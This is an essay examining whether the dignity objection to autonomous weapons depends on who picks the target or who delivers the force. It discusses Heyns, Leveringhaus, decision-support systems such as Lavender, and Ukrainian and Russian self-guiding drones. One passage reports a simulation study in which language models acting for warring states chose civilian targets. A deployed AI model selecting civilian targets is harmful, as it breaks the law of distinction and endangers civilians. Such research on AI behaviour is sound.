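# Does the dignity objection to autonomous weapons turn on who decides or on who kills?

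## The dignity objection and what counts as deciding

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once someone has activated it, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. This wording follows Directive 3000.09, the U.S. Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, and "engage" has its military meaning of releasing force against a target. The Congressional Research Service notes in its *Defense Primer* that the American definitions depend on the human operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, not on the machine's sophistication, so quite crude devices qualify. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, count missile interceptors and even landmines among them. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, though Lundgren and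 Wood, writing that November, still use the 2023 text.

The dignity objection holds that killing someone with an autonomous weapon wrongs that person, however accurate or lawful the strike. It concerns weapons that kill people, whereas the autonomous weapons in use when the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) attacked missiles, vehicles and other objects. An autonomous weapon that kills someone has also, in effect, chosen them, and people who raise the objection do not always say whether they object to the choice or the killing.

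The question also has practical importance because of a second kind of technology, targeting decision-support systems. This software analyses data and recommends targets or actions to people, who decide whether to act. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, sort such systems by function: some organise past data, some make predictions (for instance, whether a person belongs to an armed group, given whom they contact), and some recommend a course of action. The software is not inherently a weapon, but it can single people out. Skynet, a program of the U.S. National Security Agency, reportedly used records from Pakistan's mobile phone network to give each person a score, with high scores for suspected couriers of terrorist organisations. The scores reportedly informed drone strikes, although Nadibaidze and colleagues caution that Skynet was probably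 only one part of how the United States identified targets.

### The kill chain

Armed forces break an attack into steps, which soldiers call the kill chain. The U.S. Air Force, in *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, lists six of them for targets that turn up too late for the day's plan:

1. Find. Sensors or analysts detect a possible target, and someone nominates it for further investigation.
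2. Fix. Staff identify it positively as worth engaging and establish where it is.
3. Track. Sensors keep it in view. If they lose it, staff may have to fix it again, or go back to the start.
4. Target. Staff choose the desired effect and the weapon, check the no-strike list, the law of war and the likely harm to civilians, and obtain approval.
5. Engage. Someone confirms that the target is hostile, and an order to strike goes to the operator of the weapon.
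6. Assess. Staff find out whether the strike did what they wanted.

The order is looser in practice than on paper. If the aircraft that spots a target also carries the weapon, finding and fixing happen almost together, and there may be no lengthy approval process. Any of the steps can involve a machine. Lundgren and Wood therefore recommend asking about autonomy function by function, and remark that having a machine track a target whom a human has already identified is much less fraught than having a machine find the target and hand the tracking to a human. They are making a general point about definitions, not one about dignity. The two arrangements involve roughly the same amount of automation, but most readers will share the sense that they differ.

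### The objection, step by step

In its general form the dignity objection has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Every person has a dignity that limits how others may kill them, and not only whether they may.
2. A killing respects that dignity only if a human being does a certain part of it.
3. When an autonomous weapon kills, no human being does that part.
4. So killing by autonomous weapon wrongs the person killed, even if the target was lawful and the strike accurate.

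The second premise doesn't specify which part of a killing a human must do, and it can be read in two ways. On the who-decides reading, a human must determine which person dies, and a machine that in effect determines this violates the person's dignity. On the who-kills reading, a human must carry out the lethal act, and the violation consists in a machine carrying it out with no human doing so. The ICRC reports a version of the first reading, on which some people think that delegating the execution of a task to a machine may be acceptable but that delegating the decision to kill is not. It also reports a fear of machines killing humans "like vermin", which it traces to a lack of human intention in the particular act. But the image would keep some of its force even if a general had chosen every victim, so it could support either reading.

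"Lawful target" in the conclusion refers above all to distinction, the rule of the law of war that only combatants and civilians taking part in fighting may be attacked. Article 48 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish between civilians and combatants at all times. Much of the opposition to autonomous weapons is a prediction that machines will fail to do this. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested three language models as the agents of warring states in 90 simulated crises. All three chose civilian objects as targets, with breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. These were old general-purpose models in a simulation, and better ones could have lower rates. If the rates fell to zero, the objection from accuracy would no longer apply, but the dignity objection would be unaffected. *The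 AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that delegating the decision to kill violates dignity "regardless of outcomes".

The accountability objection is harder to separate from the dignity objection. The worry is that when an autonomous weapon kills wrongly, no human bears proper responsibility. A law making the commander who activates the weapon answerable for everything it does would more or less settle the legal question. But the ICRC holds that moral responsibility requires more than someone to blame, since a human must also be able to justify the use of force. The two objections are still distinct. Accountability matters to survivors, courts and the public after the strike, chiefly when something has gone wrong. The dignity objection is made on behalf of the person killed, and it applies even when nothing else is wrong with the strike.

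The dignity objection also does not settle, by itself, what anyone should do. Defenders of autonomous weapons argue that machines feel no fear or anger and so might kill fewer innocent people than soldiers do. Both sides could be right, because a killing can wrong its victim even under the policy that kills the fewest innocent people. Someone who accepts all three premises still has to weigh that wrong against the number of lives the policy would save.

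Drinkall finds two ideas of dignity in the literature. The first, the "status claim", is that nobody may reduce a person to an object of calculation. The second, the "agency claim", is that decisions affecting a person's fundamental rights must come from accountable human deliberation. The agency claim is about decisions, so it fits most easily with the who-decides reading. The status claim can support either that reading or the who-kills reading. On a popular version of it, the data-point argument, a process treats people as objects when it reduces them to data and sorts them for killing. This is a complaint about how someone became a target, but one might equally think that the indignity lies in being killed by a thing, as an animal is killed by a trap. The status claim can also apply to a process that humans run from beginning to end, if they run it coldly enough, whereas the agency claim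 applies only when responsible humans have stopped deliberating.

### Three acts inside one decision

At least three acts in the kill chain count as "the decision to kill", though people speak of it as one event. Different agents can perform these acts. The first is nomination, in the find step, when someone or something puts a particular individual forward as someone to kill. The second is the judgement that one may and should kill this person, which occupies most of the fix and target steps. The third is the order to strike now, in the engage step.

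The middle act is the easiest to overlook because it leaves the least trace. The usual evidence for it is a human's authorisation of a strike on a nominated person, but an officer can approve a name without having judged anything, and the log will look the same. Nadibaidze and colleagues describe the worry that people who work with decision-support systems become "rubber stamps". Drinkall lists reasons to expect this, including automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's suggestion and disregard evidence against it, which grows under time pressure and heavy workload. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) goes further and argues that once software has taken over data fusion and intelligence analysis, the humans who remain there are ineffectual for almost any purpose. That claim is sweeping, and it would not hold for an officer with an hour, independent sources and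 a habit of refusing. But it does show why a signature on an approval is not enough to establish who made the decision.

Judging also involves deciding both whether a person may be attacked and whether they should be. The ICRC imagines an autonomous weapon that can recognise an enemy combatant by a technical description, or signature, and attacks when a person matches it. A human looking at the same person could hold fire for reasons beyond whether the target is lawful. So even perfect compliance with the rule of distinction settles only whether the person may be attacked.

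It is also unclear how specific a name must be. An operator who attacks a particular vehicle at a particular street corner, now, has picked a target, but the ICRC's account is that someone who activates an autonomous weapon supplies a signature, an area and a period of time, without knowing which target the weapon will strike. Landmines are the extreme case, because whoever lays one knows where it is but not who will step on it. What the Pentagon calls a specific target group falls in between. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), published in the online law and security journal Just Security, gives the example of a swarm of drones launched at a particular formation of enemy tanks that scatters before the drones arrive. It is unclear under the directive whether the swarm may then hunt the tanks one by one, and just as unclear whether a human has picked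 them. The standard is presumably stricter for the dignity objection than for tanks, since the complaint belongs to an individual, and a description such as "any hostile soldier in this valley" does not pick out an individual.

Lundgren and Wood insist that machines never make decisions in any philosophically, ethically or legally relevant sense and only "execute processes". Even if they are right, the who-decides reading can still rule out some killings, because the second premise requires a human contribution and a killing without one violates it. A machine, even one without a mind, in effect chooses the person when its output settles who dies and no human judgement about that person comes between the output and the death.

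Diplomats and militaries use the phrase "meaningful human control" for these concerns, meaning that a person is involved enough in the use of force to be the real decision-maker and answerable for it. The phrase has no agreed test. For weapons, the ICRC asks for a close connection between the user's intent and what the weapon does in a specific attack, which involves measures such as the ability to switch it off and limits on where and how long it operates. Being able to switch off a decision-support system does little to protect its operators from bad advice, so for these systems Drinkall proposes instead that operators have enough time, and know enough about the system's limits, to compare its suggestions critically. The American directive's standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment", which does not require constant control of the weapon.

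### Pulling the two readings apart

*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public opinion in nine countries, classifies military AI by whether it is directly involved in applying lethal force and by how much authority humans have delegated to it. Delegated authority is a matter of degree, but reducing the two dimensions to yes-or-no questions, whether the AI delivers the force and whether it chooses the person, gives four kinds of killing.

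| | A human delivers the force | A machine delivers the force |
|---|---|---|
| A human picks the person | A soldier recognises an enemy fighter and shoots | An operator selects a target, and a Switchblade 600 drone pursues it even after losing its data link |
| A machine picks the person | Lavender, a system reportedly used in Israel's war with Hamas, names a man, an officer approves, and a pilot bombs him | A V2U, a Russian attack drone, selects and strikes a target with no operator involved |

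The V2U is in the table because of what it can reportedly do, according to Ukrainian intelligence relayed by Just Security, not because of a documented killing of a person it selected. "Picks" in the left-hand column means "names." In the Lavender case, humans still do the judging and ordering, at least formally, and how much that matters depends on what the officer does with the name.

The table classifies killings rather than machines because the same machine can fall into different cells. Anduril, an American arms company, makes a drone called the Altius that could carry out a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each target. Different orders would put the drone in another cell without any change to its hardware.

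A fully autonomous weapon such as the V2U fills both machine roles, picking the target and delivering the attack, so the feeling that it wrongs its victim does not show which role is to blame. Four positions are possible, and all of them condemn the V2U, but they differ on the mixed cases, where the machine fills only one role. If only the machine's picking matters, the Lavender type of killing violates dignity and the Switchblade type does not. If only its delivery matters, the Switchblade type violates dignity and the Lavender type does not. If either role is enough, both types do, and if both roles are required, neither does.

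Opinion surveys have mostly not separated who decides from who kills. In a 2011 survey by Moon, Danielson and Van der Loos, which the ICRC summarises, 81% of respondents opposed autonomous weapons and 53% opposed remote-controlled drones. A later survey of the American public and staff of the Dutch Ministry of Defence compared autonomous weapons with human-operated drones that had the same consequences. Lack of respect for human dignity was among the main objections. Because the consequences were the same, this suggests that the worry is not just about accuracy. But a remote pilot both picks the target and fires, so each survey compared a human doing both with a machine doing both. The two readings of the objection give the same answer in those cases.

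The best-known arguments use cases from different parts of the table. Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, considered a robot sent to kill a named commander. The philosopher Peter Asaro considered an operator approving a list of targets. The political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer considered a lawful target killed by an algorithm. Heyns's robot comes first because a human has done all the choosing and the machine does only the killing.

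## Heyns's case of a robot sent to kill a named commander

In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017), Heyns described a senior enemy commander in a building that also holds computers with his organisation's plans and some civilians who have no part in the war. He noted that the law of war may permit an air force to flatten the building, depending on how much the commander matters and how many civilians are inside. He then imagined a weapon that could go in, identify the commander and attack only him, without harming the civilians or destroying the computers. He thought this could be a case of meaningful human control, because a human has identified the specific target, the space is confined, and the weapon will strike soon after someone deploys it.

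Heyns hedges that judgement, but he is firmer about what follows from it. When a weapon is under meaningful human control and hits proper targets, he writes, the concerns about life and dignity do not arise, and there may even be a duty to use it. So a machine can kill the commander without violating his dignity, even if no soldier is nearby. Heyns says something similar about facial recognition. The programmer who identified a man as a target has already distinguished fighter from civilian, so a machine that searches for his face is not making that distinction, although a long delay between deployment and attack might change that conclusion.

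If Heyns is right about the building case, the who-kills reading is false, because a machine did the killing without violating dignity. The case doesn't settle whether a machine's choice of target is enough to violate dignity or whether the machine must also do the killing, but Heyns's remarks about computers that advise judges are relevant to that question.

Heyns might still oppose letting armies have the robot. He points out that an anti-personnel landmine could conceivably have a lawful use, but that the risk of abuse is still high enough to justify a ban. That reasoning concerns the danger to other people, so the commander could not complain on that basis.

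### "Can they do it?" and "should they do it?"

Heyns made an earlier version of the argument in 2013, in a report to the United Nations Human Rights Council as special rapporteur. The British campaign group Article 36 reports in *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* that he warned the Council of "mechanical slaughter" and called for a "collective pause" in development.

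By 2017 Heyns had organised the debate around two questions. The first, "Can they do it?", is whether machines follow the law of war at least as well as human soldiers. Heyns proposes a kind of Turing test, in which experts compare the outcomes of attacks and try to tell whether humans or machines did the targeting. He also includes the problem of who answers for a machine's mistakes in this question. He says many people consider only this question and would allow any machine that passed. The second question, "Should they do it?", assumes that the machine has passed. If the target is lawful and the missile hits it, Heyns asks, does it still matter that an algorithm, not a human, decided to launch?

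Heyns thinks it matters whether machines decide whom to kill, though his account of how much it matters changed. In 2013 he called the question "an overriding consideration" and argued that if it is inherently wrong for machines to decide whom to kill and when, no level of technical competence can justify letting them do so. In 2017 he still opposed fully autonomous weapons even if they would save lives, and compared them to torture, which human rights law forbids even where it might save lives. But he also described the choice as a judgement about all the costs and benefits, which leaves some room for the benefits to justify such weapons.

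The grounds for the objection also changed. In the 2013 paragraphs on taking humans out of the loop, Heyns appealed to humanity and moral responsibility, and did not mention dignity. A human had to decide to initiate lethal force and take responsibility for each life lost. Three years later, in *Autonomous weapons systems*, Heyns (2016) described the history of weapons as one of growing distance. Force was once "an intensely personal affair", in which the person who decided to use it was physically present. Remote-controlled drones removed that presence but left a human deciding. Autonomous weapons make humans "psychologically absent" as well, because computers determine when to release force and against whom. In the 2017 article, Heyns asked what deeper value was at stake, and answered that the right to life protects a dignified life and not mere biological existence. Heyns had helped the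 African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights to adopt this reading.

In all three texts, Heyns describes humans passing a decision to machines, and that decision covers when to kill as well as whom. This explains why he cares that the robot in the building strikes soon. If an officer named the commander and sent the robot to find him at some point in the next ten years, the officer would have decided who dies but hardly when, or in what circumstances.

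### Deciding about a person and deciding about a category

International law forbids the "arbitrary" taking of life. Heyns takes up Asaro's argument that humans may not delegate the decision to kill, and concludes that a killing without human deliberation is arbitrary, even if the victim was a lawful target. Someone must take the time to think about the particular case and sign off on the conclusion that force is necessary. Heyns requires this somewhere in the decision-making loop that leads to an attack, but not necessarily before every release of force. Once an officer has properly decided that the commander should die, nobody has to decide again before each shot.

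It is less clear what Heyns would say about an attack on a trench holding thirty people. He writes that every decision to use deadly force crosses a new threshold because each life has a unique value, and a single decision to attack the trench does not obviously involve deliberating about each person in it. He also accepts that commanders may lawfully target people as members of a category, such as the enemy's armed forces, without identifying individuals. If dignity required deliberation about each individual, much ordinary artillery fire would violate it. This problem does not arise in the commander case because there is only one target in the building.

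Heyns mainly objects that fully autonomous weapons involve deciding to kill people "in advance, in the abstract", on the basis of hypothetical scenarios. He compares them to the mandatory death penalty. He says it is widely held that legislators violate the right to life if they oblige judges to sentence to death everyone who meets certain criteria. If a state executes people at all, a judge must first have looked at the concrete case and decided that no other punishment will do.

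This analogy is useful because it involves no machine. Humans pass the law, convict the prisoner and carry out the execution, but none of them has both the particular case in front of them and the power to decide it. If that is the wrong, using a machine that attacks whoever fits a description commits it, but so does posting a sentry with orders to shoot everyone who crosses a line and no discretion to do otherwise. A human executioner does not remove the wrong, because nobody was allowed to consider the prisoner's case. The commander in the building has no such complaint, because an officer decided about him in particular and not about a category he fell into.

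Heyns's other legal analogy works less well. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Germany passed a law that let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a hijacked aircraft meant for use as a weapon. The country's constitutional court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht, struck it down in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*. Heyns cites the ruling and says that such a law is wrong partly because, again, legislators decide ahead of time, in a hypothetical case, that a certain category of people may be killed.

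The judges worried about decisions made in haste on uncertain facts, but their main objection was that the state would be killing innocent passengers and crew as a means of saving others, and so treating them as mere objects. They held that the same provision did not offend against dignity if only the attackers were aboard, since holding attackers to the consequences of their own choices treats them as responsible subjects. (They voided the provision anyway, because the federal government had no power to enact it.) The legislature had decided equally far in advance in both cases, so the advance decision can't explain the difference. A minister would still have had to give the order on the day, but the judges found that shooting down the passengers would violate their dignity even with a human making that decision.

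An enemy commander is more like the hijackers than the passengers, so the ruling gives Heyns little help with lawful targets. It doesn't refute him either, because the court stressed that hijackers could avert the attack at any time by turning away or landing. A soldier asleep in barracks has no such chance, yet the law of war lets an enemy kill him. The court was also considering the use of force outside war.

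### Whose dignity

Heyns draws on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's idea that everyone is entitled to equal concern and respect, and takes it to mean that others must treat each person as separate and irreplaceable. He argues that an autonomous weapon reduces its target to an object to destroy, literally to the ones and zeros of digital code, and makes one death indistinguishable from any other within the weapon's range.

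Taken literally, this would also count against the robot in the building, which must turn the commander into data, perhaps a template of his face, before it can find him. Yet Heyns says that the problem of reducing people to objects does not arise where human control is meaningful. So he can't mean that being measured by a sensor is undignified in itself. A more charitable reading is that the template is harmless because whoever decided to kill the commander knew more about him than it contains, and had already thought about him as a particular man with a particular role in the war.

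Heyns also thinks that autonomous weapons injure the dignity of the side that uses them. For him, part of dignity is being a moral agent, who makes choices and answers for the results. When a machine kills in a nation's name, the nation's people may lose the chance to act as moral agents in that killing. Heyns gives a longer-term version of this argument in the 2013 report. He suggests that the leaders who made the central military decisions of the world wars founded the United Nations because they had felt the consequences of those decisions. A society whose machines do its killing might never learn the same lesson.

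This complaint differs from the dignity objection because the commander could not make it on his own behalf. But it too seems to depend on who decides rather than who kills, because the people on the deploying side keep their agency as long as they make the choice and answer for it. Heyns says that autonomous weapons under meaningful control might even enhance human dignity by giving people more control over the outcomes of their actions.

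### The method of death

Some of what Heyns writes seems to support the view that the dignity objection depends on who kills. He distinguishes a good death from a bad one, and says that being killed by a machine differs from being killed by humans. In a footnote, he notes that international law forbids certain methods of execution, such as beheading and stoning, even where the death penalty is lawful. A reader might expect him to argue that killing by robot should be forbidden in the same way.

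The footnote concedes that in armed conflict the method of death is the same whether a human or a computer releases the force. Heyns says the difference is whether a machine or a human determines that such force will be used. This answers the question of deciding and killing about as directly as it could, since he counts the release of force as part of the method and locates the difference in the decision to use it.

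The concession protects him from a common criticism. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* quotes the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who finds the appeal to dignity "unusual, almost bizarre", since no tradition of warfare has ever promised soldiers a dignified death. Shells and bombs kill people horribly, and nobody thinks having a human crew makes up for it. The article replies that Scharre misunderstands the objection, which does not claim that death by robot is more horrible. Heyns could say the same. But the concession also forces him to give up his comparison with beheading and stoning, because the objection to those is an objection to the method, and he has granted that the method does not change.

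### Mercy

One of Heyns's arguments fits less neatly. He writes that a person facing an autonomous weapon cannot appeal to the enemy's humanity, even in vain, because there is a machine on the other side. Soldiers sometimes hold fire when they could lawfully shoot. Heyns's example is Franz Stigler, a German fighter pilot who came upon a crippled American bomber in December 1943 and escorted it to safety, although shooting it down would have qualified him for a medal. When soldiers use force, it must be lawful, and a human being must also think it warranted in the particular case. Autonomous weapons remove the second requirement, so they will kill people whom a soldier might have spared.

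Mercy means sparing someone the attacker may still lawfully kill, so it is separate from the rules on surrender. If the commander puts his hands up, the law protects him, and a robot that shoots him anyway fails the first of Heyns's questions. Suppose instead that he has not surrendered, and the robot finds him crying over his dead son. A commando might lower his rifle, but the officer who sent the robot does not know what is happening in the room.

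Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, base their case against autonomous weapons on such moments. They retell George Orwell's story of not shooting an enemy soldier in the Spanish Civil War. The man was running along a trench holding up his trousers, and Orwell held his fire partly because a man in that state was "visibly a fellow-creature". The law of war permits soldiers to kill enemy combatants but never obliges them to, and Shany and Shereshevsky argue that the freedom to refrain is part of human dignity, whatever the motive for using it. They emphasize choice rather than compassion partly because soldiers' emotions also lead to cruelty. They quote Heller (2023), who argues in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that anyone who counts the occasions when soldiers show compassion must also count those when they kill civilians on purpose.

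Unlike Heyns, Shany and Shereshevsky hold that human control requires an operator who can intervene in the targeting decision during the engagement itself. They deliberately exclude anything a human does beforehand. If nobody can recall the robot once it is in the building, it fails their test, however carefully an officer chose the commander as its target, but Heyns thinks it might pass his.

In *What's So Bad About Killer Robots?*, a 2018 article, the political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus holds that autonomous weapons merely execute targeting decisions that their human programmers have made, so humans decide in every case. Leveringhaus still objects to the weapons because they replace human agency at the point where force is delivered. *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?* (Leveringhaus 2022) describes this loss as an inability to revise a decision to kill. The officer who has sent the robot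 into the building can no longer revise that decision.

The mercy argument requires a human who can see the target and can still call off the attack, but that human need not do the killing. The person about to kill is usually the last one who can stop, so one person usually fills both roles. But suppose the robot sends back video, and an officer watches it and can call off the attack until the final second. The machine still fires the shot, yet there is someone to whom the commander's tears might matter. Now suppose a human gunner launches a missile at the building from far away. A human has killed the commander, as fully as gunners ever kill, but he had no more hope of mercy than he would have had from the robot acting alone. The mercy argument is therefore about who decides, and it requires that a human be able to change the decision until the last possible moment.

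Heyns can reply that the officer could have shown mercy until the robot left, and that little time has passed if it strikes within minutes. I doubt this is enough, because Stigler and Orwell were both responding to something they saw, and an officer who can't see into the room has nothing to respond to. If depriving the target of hope for mercy is a wrong in itself, using the robot does that wrong, and so does using most long-range weapons. Heyns admits that people under attack in modern war often have no real chance of appealing to anyone, but answers that the hope has so far not been completely excluded. That is true of war in general, but it doesn't distinguish the robot from the missile.

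Heyns makes a second suggestion that is also hard to reconcile with the building example. A soldier who decides on the battlefield whether to kill often accepts personal risk, and Heyns says it could be argued that only someone at risk may impose risk on others. By that standard, using the robot would be wrong, but so would using remote-controlled drones, where a human both picks the target and fires. The lack of personal risk therefore can't be what is specially wrong with letting a machine decide.

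The mercy argument may not be about dignity at all. Leveringhaus treats the loss of human agency as a separate argument from dignity, and is sceptical that a weapon programmed to kill enemy combatants violates their dignity, since combatants have no moral claim against being killed. One can regret that nobody was able to spare the commander without thinking that he had a right to the chance of being spared.

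### Computers that advise

Heyns says little about software that recommends targets, but he does write that judges can and should use computers to inform their decisions, as long as the judges make the value judgments themselves. He would hold to this even if lawyers could not tell a computer's rulings from a human's. By the same reasoning, software could propose a name if an officer then made the decision. That decision must cover both of Heyns's thresholds, so the officer must ask whether anyone should kill the man, as well as check that the software has found the right man and that the law permits killing him.

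Heyns thought it might be enough for humans to program the machine and be able to override it, provided the power to override is real. That power is an illusion if everything happens too fast for a human decision or, his 2013 report adds, if the supervisor has no practical access to the information on which the machine acted. In either case, Heyns wrote, humans are in fact out of the loop, and the supervised weapon is effectively autonomous.

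Both conditions also apply to an officer approving names. If the names arrive faster than anyone could consider them, or if the officer sees a score but none of the evidence behind it, the power to refuse is only nominal. By Heyns's reasoning, the software has then determined who dies, even though one person signs the order and another drops the bomb. That would mean a machine's choice of target is enough to violate dignity, even if a human does the killing. Heyns did not draw this conclusion, since he was writing about weapons, but he wanted meaningful human control to become a guiding principle for artificial intelligence in general.

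Shany and Shereshevsky think their objection does not apply to recommendation systems, even assuming that officers defer heavily to the software. They suggest that officers defer because they believe the software is better at identifying lawful targets, which leaves the officers free to spare a lawful target for some other reason. In their view, the officers' formal ability to choose is what matters, just as courts hold soldiers criminally responsible for what they do despite heavy pressure from comrades and superiors.

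Heyns can therefore reach the opposite verdict from Shany and Shereshevsky on both cases. Heyns may excuse the robot that nobody can recall but would condemn the approval that nobody thinks about, while Shany and Shereshevsky object to the robot but not, on this ground, to the approval. By appealing to criminal responsibility, they show that an officer who approves a name without reading it is to blame for the death, but not that the officer deliberated. A court might well convict precisely because the officer did not. For Heyns, a killing without that deliberation is arbitrary, even if someone can be punished for it afterwards.

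## Drones that complete an attack after a person picks the target

Drone crews in Ukraine now use weapons that work in a similar way to the robot Heyns imagined. The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes an attack on Borysivka, a village on the Russian border, where a Ukrainian crew believed an enemy drone team had moved into some abandoned warehouses. After Russian jamming stopped two ordinary drones, the crew used a Bumblebee, a small quadcopter from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. The pilot pointed its camera at one side of a building, the navigator checked the picture against a map and agreed that this was the target, and the pilot flicked a switch. The drone lost its radio link on the way down but still hit the wall.

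It is unclear whether the strike hurt anyone. Humans picked the building, but no human could steer or stop the weapon during the last part of its flight. If the strike did hurt someone, it therefore seems wrong on the who-kills reading but permissible on the who-decides reading.

### From marking to impact

NORDA Dynamics, a Ukrainian company, makes a module called Underdog that adds a similar ability to other manufacturers' drones. The New York Times watched a test, which went like this:

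1. The pilot flies the drone by hand, wearing video goggles, until it is near the target.
2. The pilot moves a square cursor over an object on the screen, and a small window shows a steady close-up of it.
3. The pilot selects "pixel lock", and cross-hairs settle on the object.
4. The pilot lets go of the controls, and the software steers the drone towards the object, following it if it moves.
5. The drone hits the object, unless the pilot takes back control first, which requires a working radio link.

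The target in the test was a car with a driver inside, so the pilot took back control at the last moment each time.

Crews wanted this software because jammers flood the radio frequencies that carry the pilot's commands and the drone's video. Jammers became standard around command bunkers and artillery and on expensive vehicles, so pilots tended to lose their drones close to the targets they most wanted to hit. Hills and the curve of the Earth can also block the signal at long range. Crews can get around these problems by controlling the drone through a fibre-optic cable or by letting software fly the last stretch without a link.

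By the end of 2025, NORDA had supplied more than 50,000 modules and extended the range of the lock from 400 metres to 2,000. According to a sales pamphlet described by The New York Times, Bumblebees had made more than 1,000 combat flights by spring 2025 and scored a direct hit in over 70% of self-guided attacks. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* estimates that autonomous navigation makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed.

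These figures should be treated with some caution, because some count modules delivered rather than attacks carried out, and some come from a sales pamphlet rather than an independent test. Ukrainian technicians told The New York Times that AI-enhanced weapons tend to be less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. Their account and the CSIS estimate could both be true if the estimate compares AI-enhanced drones with pilots who keep losing their signal. Drones under full human control were still far more common in 2025 and caused most battlefield wounds.

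NORDA and the Bumblebee crews mostly describe hits on objects such as trucks, artillery pieces and radar units. But people are often in or near them, and one early Bumblebee attack hit the entrance to a root cellar where Russian soldiers were sheltering. The Bumblebee's software can also recognise soldiers on foot, although a human must designate the target before it attacks. So there is good evidence that crews use these drones against people, at least by attacking vehicles and buildings with people inside.

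### Drones that pick within an area

An operator could instead set only an area and a category of target, and leave the drone to attack any match it finds there. There is much less evidence that anyone has used drones against people in this way.

The main claim comes from New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), which reports that drones in a 2024 Ukrainian test were instructed to destroy anything in a given area. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone engineer, told the magazine that there was no connection to the drones and no video, and that "everything it sees will be killed". Crews later flew piloted drones over the area and found that the attack had hit a couple of Russian soldiers and a truck. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* points out that Kokhanovskyy's word is the only evidence for this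 account. It adds that Ukraine's defence ministry currently prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a human to verify targets.

There is better evidence for a Russian attack that killed three people at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that operators sent the drone to that station, and that its software, reportedly trained to recognise propane tanks, was to choose the final target. The drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, Ukrainian experts think no human was steering because the wreckage of drones of this type had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and none of the roughly six drones in the group was transmitting radio signals.

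The Zaporizhzhia attack shows that a drone choosing its own target can kill people, but neither a human nor the drone had targeted the three people who died. Their deaths are therefore mainly evidence for the objection based on accuracy.

Ukraine is also testing a drone that chooses targets with no radio link to a pilot. Mykhailo Fedorov, the former defence minister, said it had flown strikes in Russian-occupied Crimea but was not in mass production (Kramer, 2026, *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*). In August 2026, Meduza knew of no reported deaths from those strikes, and said machine vision was being used at scale only to lock on to targets that an operator had already chosen.

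Another Ukrainian company, X-Drone, is experimenting with facial recognition that would let a drone find and kill a specific person. This would be very similar to Heyns's robot, so if the dignity objection turns on who decides, using such a drone would be more like marking a target than setting an area, even though the machine would do the searching.

### Mines, where nobody picks

A landmine goes off when someone steps on it, so nobody picks its victim. Armies have long used mines against people, and self-guiding drones now lay them. The New York Times describes a Ukrainian attack on a howitzer under a log roof. Two Bumblebees broke through the cover, a piloted drone flew inside, and a third Bumblebee scattered ten small anti-personnel mines around the site. The people who picked the howitzer did not pick who might walk up to it the next day and step on a mine.

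If the dignity objection is about who kills, it applies to a landmine, because no human carries out the lethal act. If it is about who decides, it still applies when dignity requires a human to pick the victim. It may not apply when dignity only forbids a machine to pick the victim, because a simple pressure mine goes off under anyone heavy enough, without comparing them with a description. People who find a mine as degrading as a drone that hunts within an area probably object to the lack of human choice, while those who find the drone worse probably object to a machine sorting people.

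Kokhanovskyy's drones fall somewhere between the two. If they attacked everything they saw, the operators selected the targets almost entirely by choosing the area, and the drones were something like a moving minefield. Article 36, in its 2019 note *Targeting people*, raises a related worry about armies that clear civilians out of an area so that autonomous weapons can be used there safely. Anyone who stays might then have to show that they are not a target, although the law presumes that a person is protected if there is doubt.

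The law on mines doesn't settle which version of the objection is right. Article 36 cites the stricter treatment of anti-personnel mines as a precedent for the ban it wants on autonomous weapons that target people. But a ban on mines can rest on the danger to civilians alone, as it does for Heyns.

### The comparison with guided missiles

If a drone wrongs its target by steering itself after a pilot has marked him, a guided missile may wrong its target too, because a missile that homes in on a tank after launch also steers itself towards something a human chose. Someone could condemn both, but then the dignity objection would apply to a large part of modern warfare and not specifically to autonomous weapons.

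If the dignity objection applied to these drones, it would also apply to guided missiles. Suppose two gunners aim at the same man, and one fires an ordinary shell while the other fires a missile that corrects its course. The correction makes the missile more likely to hit the man the gunner chose, but it is hard to see why it should also violate the target's dignity.

A defender of the who-kills reading could reply that the pilot does the killing, because flicking the switch is as much an act of killing as pulling a trigger. This reply accounts for guided missiles, but it makes it harder to condemn drones that choose their own targets within an area, since somebody also launches those drones intending them to kill. If launching a weapon counts as killing when a pilot has marked a man, but not when an officer has drawn a box on a map, the relevant difference seems to be that the pilot chose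 whom to kill. The defender would then be relying on the who-decides reading.

This is a good reason to doubt that having a machine deliver the force is enough to violate dignity, though it might still matter when a machine also chooses the target.

Some missiles also do more than follow a target. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, mention anti-radar missiles, an anti-tank system and an anti-ship missile that can select particular ships from a group. They apply the term "last mile" autonomy both to weapons that make the final selection within limits humans have set and to weapons that take over when an operator loses the link. They think the problems with both are generally limited to reliability, predictability and mistakes.

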